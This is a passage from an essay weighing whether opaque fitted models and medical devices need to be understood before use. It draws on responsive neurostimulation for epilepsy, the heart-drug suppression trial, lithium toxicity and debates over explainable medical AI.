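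The device stores some of its recordings, so researchers could check what happened after each burst. Rao and Rolston explain that clear examples of stimulation ending a seizure are uncommon. Patients whose recordings showed immediate suppression did no better than others. Improvement was instead associated with changes in seizure patterns that appeared before a burst or more than ten seconds after it.

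*Long-term brain network reorganization predicts responsive neurostimulation outcomes for focal epilepsy* (2021) used years of recordings made between seizures to measure connectivity, or how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Connectivity changed most in the patients who benefited most, and the change appeared within the first year. This suggests that repeated stimulation gradually makes the brain less prone to seizures. However, the evidence is a correlation, and having fewer seizures might itself change connectivity.

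Further evidence comes from deep brain stimulation for epilepsy, which follows a fixed schedule and doesn't respond to seizures. Like responsive stimulation, it takes years to reach its full effect, and Rao and Rolston consider the results of the two treatments similar. Responsive stimulation may still have some rapid effects. *State-dependent effects of responsive neurostimulation depend on seizure localization* found that it influenced hourly changes in seizure risk, though the size of the effect depended on how the electrodes delivered the current.

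Rao and Rolston propose a direct test in which doctors program the device to respond to patterns that don't occur when a seizure starts. If patients did just as well, catching seizures early would be unnecessary. The drawback is that doctors would lose the device's count of seizures.

### What the wrong explanation cost

Not knowing how the device works does not seem to have made it dangerous. Nair and colleagues found no serious adverse events from the stimulation itself, though 12.1% of patients had a serious infection at the implant site at some point.

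The belief that the device works by stopping seizures may have made the treatment less effective. It implies that surgeons should put the electrodes as close as possible to where seizures start, and that doctors should tune the device to detect them early. Rao and Rolston cite studies in which patients did better when the electrodes were near places that receive many signals from the rest of the network, or when more of the stimulation happened during periods of low seizure risk. More than a quarter of patients in the nine-year study did not get a 50% reduction in seizures, and a better explanation might have helped some of them or spared them the surgery.

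*Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy* reports that doctors now generally set the device to respond to activity between seizures. The new programming may partly explain the better results in the later study, but the comparison is uncertain because that study estimated patients' original seizure rates from memory or past records.

The mistake did fairly little harm because the trials counted seizures, the outcome patients care about. If the developers had instead counted how often a burst was followed by calmer brain activity, they would have used a measure that turned out to have little to do with who got better.

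### Drugs that did what doctors expected

In the 1980s, doctors made that more harmful kind of mistake with heart drugs. People who have many extra, early heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that an extra beat could trigger a fatal rhythm, so suppressing the extra beats should save lives. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well, and many doctors prescribed the drugs for this purpose.

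The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the reasoning on heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused mild symptoms or none. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
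| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people who took them. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not.

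The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors expected. But they also slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heart, which probably made fatal rhythms more likely in damaged tissue.

In this case a wrong explanation was worse than none, because without it doctors would have had no reason to give these drugs to people who barely noticed their extra beats. It also led doctors to check the wrong thing, each patient's heart trace, which looked better on the drug. If the patient then died suddenly, the death looked like the result of the heart disease, so only a comparison with a placebo group could reveal the harm.

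Close imitation can mislead builders in the same way, since a memory implant that accurately predicts which neurons will fire may still not help anyone remember.

### The case for understanding

The heart drug trial shows the danger of relying on a plausible mechanism alone. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that researchers normally need evidence both that a treatment makes a difference to an outcome and that a mechanism links the two before they can establish that one causes the other. Encainide had a plausible mechanism, but before the trial nobody had shown that it reduced deaths.

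Doctors accept that lithium works without knowing how, which looks like a counterexample to the thesis. Defenders can reply that the thesis requires evidence that some suitable mechanism exists, not a full description of it. This reply saves the thesis but makes it less useful to builders of imitators, because such weak evidence is easy to find. For example, anyone can show that in a system trained to copy human driving, the camera affects the steering through a neural network, but this doesn't tell us how the car will behave on ice.

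I think the stronger argument for understanding is practical. Doctors know how lithium leaves the body, even though they may not know how it steadies moods. The kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium, so when the body is short of sodium, they retain lithium as well. Doctors can therefore predict that dehydration, a low-salt diet or certain blood pressure drugs may raise lithium to a poisonous level. In the late 1940s, several Americans with heart disease died after using lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt. Their low-salt diets put them at particular risk.

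Trials alone could not replace this kind of knowledge. A hundred drugs make 4,950 pairs, and nobody will test every pair, let alone in pregnant women, people with kidney disease and other groups that trials tend to exclude. The lithium example also suggests that builders don't need to understand everything. Knowing how lithium leaves the body is enough to prevent many poisonings, even though researchers still don't know how it produces its benefit.

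### Readable models

Researchers who want to understand a fitted model can either build one that people can read or build an opaque one and try to explain it afterwards.

In a well-known example, researchers fitted several models to hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, a set of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in great danger.

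London thought instead that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the danger came from using it for a decision nobody had tested. He is right that a proper trial of that decision could have exposed the problem, but patients with asthma might have died during it. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could have spotted the problem by reading one rule.

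Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that builders should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions. She disputes that this means accepting worse predictions. Blackman and Veerapen quote a summary of her case, which says that many complex models look better only because they fit the quirks of a benchmark, and that simpler models that incorporate expert knowledge may perform more consistently. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine learning methods.

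There is little reason to choose an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. But her approach suits some imitators much better than others. People can understand a rule about age and blood pressure, but a rule about thousands of pixels or the timing of nerve signals may make sense to no one, even when it is fully visible. Readers can also mistake a correlation for a cause. Someone who knew nothing about hospitals might have concluded from the pneumonia rules that asthma protects the lungs.

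### Explanations after the fact

The other approach leaves the model as it is and uses a second method to explain its outputs. For a scan, the explanation is often a heat map showing which areas most influenced the result.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues argued in 2021 that such explanations can't justify a decision about an individual patient. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group holds that the methods may help people study a model's behaviour in general, but that a doctor looking at one case usually has to guess whether the explanation makes sense. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor may assume that the model has recognised the kidney, but the map would look the same if the model were responding to an irrelevant feature in the same place.

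Cinà and colleagues accept this for images but think the problem is less serious for medical records, where each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation shows that a prediction depended mainly on a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether that is reasonable. They also argue that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before spending money on a trial.

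Medicine's record gives some reason to be careful with that second use. Experts screening treatments for plausibility in the 1980s would have approved encainide and might well have rejected lithium. It makes sense to investigate a model further when it seems implausible, but not to test it less because it seems plausible.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They think many worries about opaque systems are really about poor training data or testing. They also point out that a system can give a sensible-looking explanation for a wrong answer.

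### How far the comparison with drugs reaches

Cinà and colleagues call the comparison between opaque AI and unexplained drugs misguided, partly because hospitals already demand more understanding for some tools than for others. For example, only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can go wrong in ways that an operator needs to control. That is fair, but I think drugs and imitators differ in bigger ways.

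A drug is the same substance for everyone who takes it, so a trial in one group is evidence about how it will affect other patients. Even so, the trial of the heart drugs encainide and flecainide needed nearly 1,500 people to measure the harm reliably. If only eight people had taken the drugs, the number in the first human trial of a memory implant, there would have been about a 50% chance of seeing no deaths.

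Adding patients to a trial helps less when each device is different. A memory implant's model is fitted to one person's recordings, so a trial of 1,000 implants would test the fitting procedure. It could show that the procedure produces a harmful device 2% of the time without showing which patients have one. Responsive neurostimulation has a milder version of this problem, since doctors adjust it for each patient. *Multicenter Post-approval Study of the RNS System in Focal Epilepsy* reports a median reduction in seizures of 82%, but a quarter of patients had a reduction of 29.2% or less.

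Doctors could test an individual device by switching it on and off on randomly chosen days and comparing the results. This would work well if the effects came and went quickly, but it would be misleading for responsive neurostimulation, whose benefit builds up over years. Designing even this simple test therefore requires some idea of how the device works.

Imitators also differ from drugs because their builders update them. If the makers of encainide had changed its formula every month, patients in the trial would have taken about ten different drugs on average, and nobody could have told which ones were killing them. Builders who update an imitator monthly face the same difficulty unless they can show that the new version behaves like the old one wherever it matters.

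Imitators may also be more sensitive than drugs to their surroundings. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. When a hospital in Thailand tried it, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable. Drugs can also work differently in different people, but their effects don't depend on a clinic's lighting.

In one respect, copied insulin controllers and distilled language models are easier to test than drugs, because engineers can try them in huge numbers of unusual situations without harming anyone. Drug companies can't test a pill this way, and neither can the builders of a memory implant, who have no simulator that shows whether a person will remember.
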